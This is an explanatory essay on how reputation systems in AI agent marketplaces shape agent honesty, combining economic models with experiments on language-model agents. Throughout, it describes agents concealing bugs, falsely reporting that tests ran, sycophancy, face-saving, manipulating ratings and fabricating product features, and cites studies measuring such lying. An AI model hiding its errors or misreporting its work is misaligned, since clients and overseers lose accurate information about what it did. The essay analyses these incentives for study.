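# Reputation-based resource allocation and whether it teaches AI agents to defend their standing

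## What reputation-based allocation is, and three ways to defend a standing

Reputation-based resource allocation means giving work, money, computing power or continued use to those with better records of past conduct. Lenders do it with credit scores and shoppers with seller ratings. Marketplaces now do it with AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision and sometimes hire one another. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 66 million payments between March and August 2026 on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services by itself. The median payment was one cent, and the payments totaled $6.1 million. Buyers there face about 50,000 providers, and anyone can list a service under any description. A record of past work helps a buyer choose, but it also gives an agent something to protect. The question is whether this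 makes agents better at their work or at protecting their image.

For example, a coding agent might sell bug fixes on a marketplace of this kind. Clients rate each job from one to five stars, the site shows the average next to the agent's bids, and clients mostly hire from the top of the list. While reusing a function it delivered to a client last week, the agent notices that the function drops the last record of every file it reads. The client has accepted the work, paid for it and left five stars, and nobody but the agent knows about the bug.

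The agent's reputation is what others believe about its ability or honesty, based on its past conduct. The star average is a reputation score, a published number or record that summarises past ratings. The rater is whoever supplies the judgement behind the score, and may be a person, a program or another model. An allocation rule turns scores into shares of work or resources. On this imagined site the rule is only a habit of hiring whoever has the highest scores, but a platform can have a written rule. The agent's standing is its reputation together with the jobs and money that depend on it. The agent puts that standing at risk by telling the client about the dropped records.

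Real sites come close to this. NEAR Agent Market is a freelance-style platform for agents, and its guide, *Agent Market Skill*, lists bug fixes and code review among the work on offer. Payment is released from escrow when the client accepts the work, so an agent that finds a fault afterwards mainly risks losing future work. On one software job, the site showed stars beside three of the four bids. The client chose a three-star agent that asked for 14 NEAR (the platform's currency) and three days. Another three-star agent offered to do it for 12 NEAR in six days, so the client must have considered more than stars.

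Clients use ratings because they cannot see how able an agent is before hiring it, or how carefully it works afterward. Economists call the first problem hidden quality, and past results help clients estimate it. The second problem is hidden effort. Ratings help here because an agent that expects the next client to read its record has a reason to take care now. The bug puts these two purposes in conflict. A confession gives the client two pieces of evidence that a single star average cannot show separately. It shows that the agent made a mistake, which lowers the client's estimate of its ability, and that the agent checks its old work and reports what it finds, which is the conduct a client would most like to encourage.

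### Allocation rules for AI agents

EvoMap is a live marketplace where agents publish reusable solutions to technical problems and compete for paid tasks, or bounties. EvoMap's *Reputation System* describes a score from 0 to 100, with every newcomer starting at 50. An agent can gain up to 25 points from the share of its work that passes review, and up to 25 more from a quality index and evidence that other agents use the work. It loses points for rejections, removals and rule violations. The score affects search ranking and sets pay and access to bounties as follows.

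| Reputation score | Bounties the agent may claim | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 65 and above | any size | full |
| 40 to 64 | under 10 credits | full |
| 30 to 39 | under 5 credits | full |
| 20 to 29 | under 5 credits | half |
| below 20 | under 1 credit | half |

The formula can be used to calculate what the coding agent stands to lose by admitting a fault. Suppose it has published 30 pieces of work, all of which passed review, and has a score of 66. If EvoMap revokes one, the pass rate falls by a thirtieth, which lowers the score by 0.83 points, and the penalty for revocations lowers it by another 0.83. If the other terms stay the same, the agent is left with about 64.3 points and can no longer claim bounties of ten credits or more. It would have lost 1.5 points instead of 1.7 if reviewers had rejected the piece before publication. EvoMap defends the heavier penalty by arguing that released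 work may already have misled other agents, which is reasonable. But its published overview for agents also lists a "revoke" command for withdrawing their own work. If the formula treats a voluntary withdrawal like a forced removal, an agent in this position would lose access to those bounties by admitting a fault, and could keep it by staying silent until somebody else found the fault.

Models also act as raters on EvoMap. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 128,000 agents and about 1.5 million items published there. The site picks a single winner for each bounty using a weighted mix of an evaluation by Google's Gemini model, the quality index, execution history and votes. The top tenth of agents received 74% of bounty credits.

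A second marketplace, Agentverse, allocates attention instead of setting thresholds. According to Agentverse's *Ranking*, a higher rating makes an agent more likely to appear in listings and to receive calls from other agents. Completed tasks, positive feedback, a well-written description and, to a small degree, a recognisable avatar all raise an agent's position. A good description helps buyers find the right agent, but an avatar gives no information about how well the agent works.

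Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) give the most detailed proposal for basing such decisions on reputation in *AgentReputation*, a framework for decentralised markets in software work. They object to using a single score because it mixes different kinds of work and gives a quick automated check as much weight as an expert's review. Instead, they keep a separate record, or "reputation card", for each kind of task, and weight each entry by how recent it is and how rigorous the check was. A "policy engine" uses the relevant card to determine which agent gets the task, what data and tools the agent may use, and how closely the result is checked. It may also require collateral, which the agent forfeits if its work is poor.

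Chishti and colleagues illustrate their design with two agents competing to audit a smart contract that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, plus ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers put its success rate on the audits at 85%. A plain average favours the first agent. The policy engine ignores the debugging cards, prefers the second agent for its expert-reviewed audits, and either rejects the first or requires a larger deposit from it. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design on working agents. It deals better with hidden quality than a star average does. It changes less for the agent with the undisclosed bug, because each entry has a field for later disputes, reversals and penalties, but none to record whether a client found an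 error or the agent reported it.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, imagine markets that trace credit back through every agent that contributed to a result. Agents that prove useful could charge more, and their accumulated reputation would reinforce their "standing and desirability". Digitally signed credentials, such as a marketplace's certificate that a seller had completed its transactions, would make the record readable by machines. For sharing out computing power, however, they propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget regardless of reputation, because agents of unequal ability would otherwise accumulate unequal advantages.

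### Sycophancy, impression management and face-saving

An agent can defend its standing by doing good work or by trying to influence the beliefs of those who judge it. The second approach includes three behaviours that need separate names.

Sycophancy is telling raters what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. For example, the client writes that the code is beautifully clean and will go live tomorrow, and the agent agrees. This reply protects the client's image as a person of good judgement, and the agent's rating benefits indirectly. Impression management is shaping what observers see so that one's ability, confidence or success looks greater than it is. The agent includes a correction in the next update but labels it "performance improvements", so the client never learns that records went missing. Face-saving is protecting one's own image after somebody has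 threatened it. The client finds the missing records and complains, and the agent blames the client's files or questions the competence of whoever ran the check. Impression management and face-saving both protect the agent's own image, but impression management happens before anyone else has raised a doubt and face-saving happens after.

Social science gets the term "face" largely from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose essay *On Face-Work* appeared in 1955. He defined face as the favourable image that people claim through the part they play in an encounter, and they keep it only as long as others go along with the performance. He distinguished a defensive concern for one's own face from a protective concern for other people's, which is close to the distinction between face-saving and sycophancy. In his account, people feel embarrassed when they lose face, but applying the term to an AI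 agent requires only a pattern in what the agent tells people when its image is at stake.

Definitions like these can easily include harmless behavior. For example, an agent might write, "Thank you for the clear specification. One function loses the last record of each file, and here is the fix." This is not sycophancy, because the courtesy spares the client's feelings without harming the client. It would be sycophancy if the agent softened the message so much that the client mistook the data loss for a cosmetic flaw. One practical test is to reverse the client's stated opinion and ask again. The agent should describe the bug the same way both times, though its tone may change with the client's mood.

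A justified refusal to back down is harder to judge, because from outside it looks just like face-saving. Suppose a client insists that an agent's date calculation fails in leap years, and the agent reruns it, shows that it does not fail, and holds its ground. The refusal preserves the agent's image, but the evidence justifies it. To check for face-saving, a tester could give the agent the same complaint about a stranger's code. If the agent concedes the point there but resists when the code is its own, it is probably protecting its image. Training agents always to yield would not solve this, since yielding to a mistaken client is sycophancy. Repairing an image can also be honest. Goffman counted the apology among the ordinary ways of restoring face, and an agent that apologizes and supplies a working fix misleads nobody.

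Psychologists often use "impression management" for any effort to impress, including an honest description of one's strengths. The narrower definition applies only when an agent makes itself look better than it is. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, drew a similar line when they measured lying by AI merchants in a simulated market. They counted an advertised feature as fabrication only if the product lacked it, so a merchant could advertise a true feature that was missing from its briefing. That standard is easy to apply but too lenient here, because a selection of true facts can also mislead. The veteran debugger in the *AgentReputation* example would be practicing impression management if it bid for the security audit by quoting its 92% success rate without saying what kind of work the figure came from, even though everything in the bid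 was true.

### Calculation, training and selection

Suppose the coding agent says nothing about the dropped records. It may have calculated during the task that silence was to its advantage, training may have taught it to stay silent, or selection may have favored agents that stay silent. The silence looks the same in all three cases, but a remedy that works on one cause may do nothing about another.

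With calculation, the agent works out from its situation that disclosure will lower its rating by a star. Changing the penalty for disclosure should then change its behavior without retraining. Yang and colleagues have the clearest evidence that language models can respond in this way. In their study, models acting as merchants wrote competing product listings, and when they were only told to be honest, between 63% and 80% of listings still had invented features. Merchants fabricated freely when their star rating stayed high regardless of complaints, and much less when complaints lowered their rating and with it their sales. The same models ran under both conditions, so a difference in training cannot explain the gap. However, whenever a merchant's score fell, the researchers also inserted a short note reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them.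 A placebo note with the same timing ruled out a mere reaction to being reminded of something. But stating the rating rule in the instructions did not by itself produce the same self-correcting reasoning, so an agent may have a stake in its reputation and fail to act on it.

Training can leave a model with a habit that no longer depends on the stakes. The most relevant training method here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts, as a number, how much people would like a response. They then adjust the original model over many rounds towards responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model can inherit the blind spots of the people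 who made the choices. If they preferred confident answers to candid ones whenever they could not check the facts, the adjusted model will lean towards confidence.

The reward in RLHF is a signal used to adjust the model's weights. The model does not receive or spend it, and its future jobs do not depend on it. A model could therefore learn to hide mistakes without ever having had a standing to lose, and continue hiding them on a platform that keeps no scores. Whether it also comes to care about scores themselves is a separate question. Notes that an agent carries in memory from job to job are an intermediate case, because they outlast the task but a developer can delete them without retraining the model.

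Selection is the spread of a trait because people or platforms keep, copy or give more work to the agents that have it. The agents don't need to reason or learn. Imagine a hundred coding agents, some of which always report their old bugs. If reporting loses them stars, clients drift away and their owners retire them. The agents that remain are the ones that stay quiet about their bugs, though none of them ever considered the consequences of reporting. EvoMap describes feedback from use as "natural selection" among the solutions that agents share, and expects the good ones to survive. But Ye and colleagues found that, among groups of similar solutions, 93% of those that agents picked up were older than nine-tenths of their rivals. Older solutions had more time to attract users, so age may explain part of their success, and being chosen doesn't show that a solution is good. If an owner discovered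 that the quiet agents had won for a similarly poor reason, the owner could change the allocation rule the same day. But the surviving agents would still be quiet about their bugs, and the new rule could not favor more candid agents until some appeared.

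## When the fear of losing a reputation keeps an agent honest

The quiet agents in that example do well only because clients never find out about their bugs. If clients do find out and take their business elsewhere, honesty can be more profitable, even for an agent that aims only to earn as much as possible. This is the best argument for allocating work by reputation. This method needs no court, no detailed contract and no knowledge of what goes on inside the agent, but it depends on conditions that economists have worked out precisely.

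### What a good record has to be worth

Suppose a coding agent can save 30 credits of computing power by skipping the tests on a job and telling the client it ran them. Clients pay an agent with a clean record 5 credits more per job, and they pay in advance, so the agent keeps the premium on the current job whatever it does. But if the client discovers the lie, every later client hears of it and the agent loses the premium on all future jobs.

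Future premiums count for less than present ones, because demand may dry up or the owner may retire the agent. Let δ be the weight of the next job relative to this one. If there is always a 90% chance that another job will follow, δ is 0.9. The next premium is then worth 5 × 0.9 today, the one after that 5 × 0.9², and so on, which adds up to 5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 45 credits. Cheating brings in 30 and puts 45 at risk, so honesty pays. In general, where g is the one-time gain from cheating, the agent has reason to stay honest if

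g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × premium.

The result is very sensitive to δ. At 0.9 the fraction equals 9, but at 0.8 it is only 4, so the same premium protects just 20 credits and the agent does better by cheating. The break-even point in this example is about 0.86. So an owner who often replaces agents gives them less reason to be honest, even if clients are as vigilant as before.

The calculation also assumes that clients always find out. If they find out with probability q, the expected loss is 45q, and honesty is worthwhile only if q is at least two-thirds. Clients might not notice the dropped records from the earlier example for years, so q could be far lower in that case. An agent that can easily return under a new name also has less to lose, however often clients catch it.

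### How a little doubt sustains a reputation

The formula assumes that another job is always possible. If everyone knows the agent will retire after its twentieth job, it has no future premium to protect on that job, so it cheats, and the client expects it to. Good conduct on the nineteenth job therefore can't affect what happens on the twentieth, so the agent cheats on the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier job, back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten described this reasoning in a story about a chain store and found the conclusion hard to believe.

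*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a little uncertainty about a monopolist's payoffs can give it a reason to protect its reputation. The monopolist faces a series of rivals, each deciding whether to enter one of its markets. It can fight an entrant with a price war, which costs it 1, or share the market and get 0. If the rival stays out, the monopolist earns *a*, which is more than 1. The rival gains *b* if the monopolist shares and loses 1 − *b* if it fights. An ordinary, or "weak", monopolist would never fight over a single market. But if the rivals think there is a small chance that it is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share, a weak monopolist has a reason to fight early entrants. Sharing even once would reveal that it is weak, and all the later rivals would enter.

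A rival stays out if the probability that the monopolist is strong exceeds *b*ⁿ, where n is the number of markets still to be contested. Kreps and Wilson give an example where *b* is one half and the probability starts at 0.1. With four markets left, the threshold is 1/16 and the rival stays out. With three left, it is 1/8, so the rival enters, and a weak monopolist fights with probability 1/3. Since a strong monopolist always fights, the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. A rival that sees a fight raises its estimate that the monopolist is strong from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. In the last market, a weak monopolist always gives way. With the same *b*, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a strong monopolist keeps rivals out while more than ten markets remain.

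The reasoning about price wars also applies to honesty. The strong monopolist corresponds to an agent that always runs its tests, however demanding they are, and the rivals correspond to clients. An agent that would rather skip the tests has a reason to run them for most of its career, because clients can't tell it apart from the conscientious kind and a single discovered lie would reveal which kind it is. Near the end of its career, it starts to cheat. Unlike the monopolist, which seldom has to fight because the threat keeps rivals away, the agent must do careful work on every job.

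Kreps and Wilson also considered a monopolist that discounts the future. It gives way to the first entrant if its discount factor δ is below 1/(*a* + 1). This is the honesty condition in another form, where 1 is the one-time saving from not fighting and *a* is the premium.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern with a different kind of doubt. Their rivals suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Without that suspicion, a rival would expect the firm to share the next market even after seeing it fight every previous entrant, because past behavior would carry no information about the future. In their model, a reputation is worth more the longer the firm expects to use it and the less it discounts later profits. They also point out that with an endless series of rivals, it is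 easy to find an equilibrium in which the threat to fight is credible, but many other equilibria exist. The honesty condition also leaves room for other equilibria. If clients expect every agent to cheat and pay no premium for a clean record, an agent gains nothing by keeping one.

These models require clients to be unsure whether an agent is honest by disposition or only when honesty benefits it, and people who hire AI agents can rarely tell. A known end date is a more practical worry. If an owner announces that an agent will shut down on Friday, and the agent can factor that in, the clients it serves on Thursday have the least protection.

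### Why the incentive fades

A clean record can also encourage effort through what economists call career concerns, the incentive to influence how others judge one's ability because future work depends on it. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models a manager whose output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. At the start, neither the manager nor employers know the manager's ability. Employers see only the output, and they pay in advance what they expect the manager to produce. Extra effort raises output, and if employers mistook the increase for ability, they would pay more in every later period.

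In equilibrium, managers can't make themselves seem more talented by working harder, because employers work out how much effort to expect and subtract it before judging ability. Managers still have to make the effort, because slacking would look like a lack of talent. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race.

The pressure is greatest at the beginning. Suppose employers learn as much from the first result as they knew beforehand. They give it a weight of one half in their new estimate of ability. The second result gets a weight of one third and the tenth only one eleventh. If δ is 0.9, effort that adds a dollar to output in the first period raises the manager's later pay by $1.56 in present value. In the tenth period, the same effort raises it by 53 cents. The manager would choose the efficient level of effort if this return were exactly a dollar, so in this example the manager works too hard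 at first and too little later. As employers become certain of the manager's ability, effort falls towards zero.

Incentives last longer if ability keeps changing, because employers then never finish learning about it. With the same δ, if the changes in ability from one period to the next have the same variance as luck, the return on a dollar's worth of effort settles at 85 cents. If their variance is a hundredth as large, it settles at 46 cents. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in this part of Holmstrom's paper and clarifies its assumptions, but the results "remain qualitatively the same".

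For AI agents, this incentive could fade quickly. The operator of a marketplace that hosts a thousand copies of one model can pool their records and learn as much about the model in days as employers learn about a human manager in years. A new model version or an unfamiliar kind of task would bring back the uncertainty and the incentive to make an effort. However, effort in Holmstrom's basic model always produces something of value. An agent would have the same incentive to improve its measured results without improving its work, if it could, and Holmstrom concluded that career motives can do harm as well as good.

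A reputation for honesty can wear out too. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied a long-lived player that deals with a series of short-lived ones, who see only noisy signals of its actions. The long-lived player is either committed to one way of acting or an ordinary player that maximizes its own payoff. Cripps and colleagues proved that if the committed way of acting would not be an equilibrium choice for the ordinary player in a single encounter, the short-lived players will almost certainly learn eventually that they are dealing with an ordinary player.

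This happens because one new signal does little to change a belief that rests on a long record. As a rough illustration, a one-star rating lowers a 4.9-star average by 0.35 after ten reviews, but by only 0.004 after a thousand. An agent with a long record therefore loses almost nothing by being careless once. It can reason the same way on each later job, and eventually the bad results form a pattern that clients can recognize. With perfect monitoring, the first lapse would expose the agent, which is why a reputation can then last indefinitely.

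An example from Cripps and colleagues shows how much an agent can gain from a reputation before it wears out. In an agent marketplace version of the example, a client offers a large or a small contract, and the agent works carefully or carelessly. The agent earns 2 for careful work and 3 for careless work on a large contract, and 0 and 1 on a small one. The client prefers to offer the large contract only if careful work is at least as likely as careless work. Suppose careful work produces a good report 90% of the time and careless work 30% of the time. If clients know that the agent is the ordinary kind, it can average at most 1.83 per job, however patient it is. But if they see a small chance that it is committed to careful work, a sufficiently patient agent can be sure of an average close to 2. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had already proved this second result, which is compatible with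 the reputation eventually wearing out because it concerns the average as calculated at the start.

The theorem does not specify how long the decline takes, so an agent might retire before the decline matters. The agent also doesn't have to become careless all the time once clients know what kind of agent it is. Clients can still offer large contracts more often after a good report, and in one simple equilibrium where they do, the agent works carefully half the time. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a lasting reputation requires some process that keeps renewing uncertainty about what kind of player someone is. Giving recent work more weight, as Chishti and colleagues propose for their reputation cards, should have a similar effect, because an agent with a long record would still have something to lose from its next failure.

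### What happened to eBay sellers

Evidence from a real market supports part of this theory. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked sellers on eBay. When a seller received its first negative rating, its sales went from growing by 5% a week to shrinking by 8% a week. If each rate lasted for four weeks, a seller that started with 100 sales a week would end up with 72 instead of 122. Buyers evidently punish a bad rating, as the honesty condition requires.

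It is harder to tell whether fear of this punishment kept sellers honest. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage to sales. A seller that already has a bad rating has less reputation to protect, so it may well take less care. But buyers may also complain more readily about a seller that others have complained about, or the first bad rating may have been an early sign that the business was in trouble.

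Sellers' behavior before they leave a market is similarly hard to interpret. On eBay, sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Kreps and Wilson's model would predict this if sellers who planned to leave were using their good reputations to cheat buyers. The same pattern would appear if honest sellers fell behind on their orders, collected bad ratings and gave up.

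### Tests with language-model agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of 20 agents with and without a reputation system, keeping everything else the same. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and their instructions described half of them as self-interested and the other half as altruistic or community-minded. In the paper's reputation system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short assessment of its partner and itself after an encounter and scores both from −1 to 1. It can then gossip about the partner to a third agent, and it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future rounds.

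The agents played three games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. In the second, residents of a community choose whether to join a voluntary program to save electricity, which is inconvenient for them but good for everyone. In the third, one agent invests money with another. The second agent doubles the money and can then keep to the agreed split or break it. The table shows the average rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds.

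| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Each figure is an average over five runs, and the results for gossip alone varied widely in two of the games. But the difference between the full system and no system is much too large to be due to chance. It also appeared when Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with other models. Cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus, and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

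The honesty condition can account for this pattern. A lone defector gains 2 points immediately. If its victim and everyone else then refuse to cooperate with it, it loses 2 points in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain when δ is at least one half. But a group can also become more cooperative without any member acting to protect its standing, if the cooperative agents find one another and drop the rest. Ren and colleagues saw this sorting in their networks, where agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and left the defectors isolated. Their comparisons cannot separate the two explanations, because removing reputations took away both the agents' assessments of possible partners and their assessments of themselves.

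The electricity program gives the best hint that sorting does not fully explain the results. Each agent decided for itself whether to join, so a change of contacts could raise the participation rate only by changing some agents' decisions. A rate of 85% means about 17 of the 20 agents joined, including at least seven of the ten instructed to put their own comfort first.

Concern for standing may have led those agents to join, but they also had other reasons. They talked to one another between decisions, and about 90% of the gossip was positive, including praise for neighbors who supported the program. RepuNet also had each agent assess its own honesty, competence and willingness to help. The agent based this assessment on its description of itself and its memory of past encounters, so the result could differ from what others thought of it. An agent that has to grade its own helpfulness after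 every encounter might become more helpful without considering how its next partner will see it. To isolate the effect of concern for standing, an experimenter could assign partners at random, drop the self-assessments, and vary only whether an agent knows that its next partner will see its record.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ruling out partner choice, because its agents could not change neighbors. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents built up industry and armies, attacked one another to seize productive capacity, and drew on a shared natural resource, the biosphere. If it ran out, they all lost. Each agent announced whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. In the reputation-memory condition, agents also saw how well each neighbor's past announcements had matched its actions. The experimenters separately varied whether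 the instructions permitted lying.

Reputation memory raised the share of the biosphere left at the end from 40% to 54% for agents without permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% for agents with it. The biosphere ran out in 13% of runs without reputation memory and in none with it. More agents also survived, though fewer than half did even in the best condition.

But the agents did not become more truthful. Their announcements did not match their next action 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it, and reputation memory left the overall rate about the same. It also barely affected the number of attacks. It reduced only one kind of deception, promising peace and then attacking, which made up no more than about 2% of announcements in any condition. The mismatch rates probably overstate lying, since Bhandary and colleagues counted every mismatch as a lie, including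 threats the agent may have changed its mind about.

The most likely explanation is that agents used their neighbors' records to decide which announcements to believe, but did little to protect their own. The memory feature showed them how truthful their neighbors had been, but did not automatically penalize a bad record. In terms of the honesty condition, the premium for truthfulness was small or zero, so there was little reason to expect agents to become more truthful. The merchants that Yang and colleagues studied, who had sales to lose, did become more honest.

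## When concern for reputation makes conduct worse

Concern for reputation keeps an agent honest when the conduct that looks good to clients also serves them. But sometimes the right choice for a client looks just like what a dishonest agent would do, which gives an agent with a good reputation a reason to choose something worse for the client.

### The honest mechanic

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an extreme case of this. Each car that comes to a garage needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to make the right repair, as the customer does, but there is a small chance that the mechanic is a cheat who replaces every engine. Customers can see the mechanic's past repairs but never learn what those cars needed.

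Suppose the right repair is worth 10 to the customer, the wrong one costs 20, and staying away gives 0. A mechanic who always makes the right repair is worth 10 per visit, while a cheat gets it right half the time and is worth −5 on average. If customers expect honest mechanics to make the right repair, they will come as long as the probability of a cheat is at most two-thirds. Suppose that probability starts at 5%. A mechanic with only one customer would have no reputation to protect, and that customer could expect to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25.

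The mechanic's record starts to matter when there is a long line of customers. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half of all cars, and a cheat replaces it in every car. By Bayes' rule, each replacement therefore doubles the odds that the mechanic is a cheat. The odds begin at 1 to 19 and rise to 2 to 19 after one replacement and 4 to 19 after two.

| Engines replaced in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
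|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cheat | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% |

A single tune-up, on the other hand, clears the mechanic completely, because a cheat never does one.

An honest mechanic's first five cars will all need engines one time in 32. If the sixth car needs one too, replacing the engine earns the mechanic 10 today, but it raises the probability that the mechanic is a cheat to 77%, and no customer comes again. A tune-up leaves the car broken and costs the mechanic 20 today, but it proves honesty and keeps customers coming. If δ is 0.9, as in the earlier example, those future jobs are worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, so the useless tune-up brings 70 in total, compared with 10 for the right repair. With these payoffs, the mechanic does better with the tune-up whenever δ is above 0.75.

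The sixth customer can work this out. An honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a cheat will replace the engine whatever it needs. Either way the repair is right only half the time, so the customer stays away. Five replacements in a row are therefore already enough to end the mechanic's business, which gives the mechanic the same reason to avoid an engine replacement on the fifth car. The fifth customer foresees this and stays away, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though the probability that the mechanic is honest is 95%.

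This version leaves out a mechanic who lies only some of the time, but a proof in Wolitzky's lecture notes *Reputation in Markets* (2024) covers that case. The proof starts from the highest level of suspicion at which anyone would still hire the mechanic. Customers hire at that level only if the mechanic makes the right repair reasonably often, so an engine replacement would push suspicion above it and end the business. A patient mechanic would then rather do a tune-up, which contradicts the assumption that customers were getting the right repair. The proof also assumes that customers always return to a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, customers may hire occasionally, but an honest mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as δ approaches 1.

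A higher δ made good conduct easier to sustain in the honesty condition from the previous section, but here it makes conduct worse, because a mechanic who cared less about future customers would simply fix the car.

Customers in real markets reward experts for good news. In California's vehicle emission inspections, drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, according to *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*. Garages with high failure rates also lost business from drivers in general. The prospect of losing customers could tempt an honest garage to pass a dirty car, but it could also deter a dishonest one from failing clean cars to sell repairs.

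### When the result holds and when it fails

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies which features of the story matter. Customers must be free to stay away, and while they stay away they learn nothing new about the mechanic. Any conduct that would attract customers must sometimes produce a result that looks like a cheat's work, as honest repair does when an engine has really worn out. The mechanic must also have some way to make that result less likely and all the others more likely, such as doing only tune-ups. Losing every customer must be the worst outcome the mechanic can face, since otherwise customers could deter pointless tune-ups with a harsher punishment.

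The last condition concerns incorruptible mechanics, who make the right repair whatever it does to their business. If customers in the numerical example thought a mechanic had more than a one-third chance of being incorruptible, they would always come, even if all other mechanics got half their repairs wrong. A tiny chance of a strong monopolist was enough in Kreps and Wilson's model, but here, when cheats and incorruptible mechanics are both rare, the incorruptible ones must be far more common than the cheats to keep the market from failing. For AI agents, training would have to produce this incorruptibility. Clients could forgive a run of expensive recommendations only if they had good grounds to think that the model reports what it finds regardless of its rating.

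An honest mechanic can also escape by proving their honesty in a harmless way. Ely and colleagues add the option of giving the customer money. In the example, the gift must be at least 5 to change anything, which is enough to make a visit worthwhile even if the mechanic did only tune-ups. Since a cheat never gives anything away, one gift of this size proves that the mechanic is honest, and they can repair cars honestly from then on.

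Ely and Välimäki showed that the market can also avoid the loss when customers are regulars who, like the mechanic, care about the future. A regular customer can risk a bad repair today to find out whether the mechanic is worth coming back to. Someone passing through town gains nothing from finding out, and agent marketplaces with many one-time buyers are closer to this case.

Showing customers how the repairs turned out helps less than one might expect. Ely and colleagues consider a version in which later customers see whether each car ran afterward. As long as the mechanic sometimes misdiagnoses a car, however rarely, a very patient mechanic still ends up with almost nothing, because a failed tune-up could be an honest mistake and still shows that the mechanic is no cheat.

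Deleting old records doesn't solve the problem either. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) studies customers who see only a mechanic's most recent jobs. If they can see many jobs, the market still fails, because bad signals keep customers away and their absence then deters later customers. If they can see only a few, the mechanic has no reason to worry about bad signals, but the record is too short to change anyone's decision. No fixed cutoff gives customers useful information without also tempting the mechanic to act badly to protect a reputation.

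Ely and colleagues also give an example in which the reputation consists of ratings. A teacher decides whether to teach well and whether to manipulate the students' evaluations. Honest evaluations are good 90% of the time after good teaching and 10% of the time after bad teaching, while manipulated ones are always good. If students had no doubts about the teacher and there were only one class, the teacher would teach well and leave the evaluations alone. But if there are many classes to come and a small chance that the teacher is one who always teaches badly, even a good teacher has to worry about the 10% chance of an undeserved bad evaluation. Manipulation removes that risk, but it also removes the reason to teach well, so students who foresee it don't enroll.

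### Advice that avoids the look of bias

The mechanic loses customers, but an adviser can keep the client and still become useless, as Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness*. In his model, an adviser sees evidence on a yes-or-no question that is usually, but not always, right. A good adviser wants the client to make the best decision, while a biased one always wants the client to say yes. After deciding, the client learns the truth and revises his or her opinion of the adviser. They then face a second question of the same kind.

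One of Morris's examples is a financial adviser who may be trying to unload surplus stock on the client. Suppose the evidence is right 75% of the time, a biased adviser always recommends buying, and the client thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is unbiased. If an unbiased adviser reports truthfully, the client's trust changes as follows:

| Advice and outcome | Probability that the adviser is unbiased |
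|---|---|
| Before any advice | 80% |
| "Buy", and the stock does well | 75% |
| "Buy", and the stock does badly | 50% |
| "Don't buy", whatever happens | 100% |

The first change comes from Bayes' rule: 0.8 × 0.75/(0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2) = 0.75. The adviser loses trust for a recommendation that was honest and correct. This is harsher than in the garage case, where customers never learned that the engine replacement was necessary.

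The good adviser in Morris's model wants the client's trust only so that its advice will be believed next time. But if the second decision matters sufficiently more than the first, the adviser protects that trust by avoiding the word "buy" the first time. This makes the word more damaging to anyone who says it, so biased advisers have less reason to say it too. In the end both types give the same advice, and the client learns nothing from it.

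Clients may still gain from keeping track of an adviser's record. A biased adviser slants its advice less when it has a reputation to protect, and the client learns something about whom to trust later. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the values assumed. Advice is certain to become worthless only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones.

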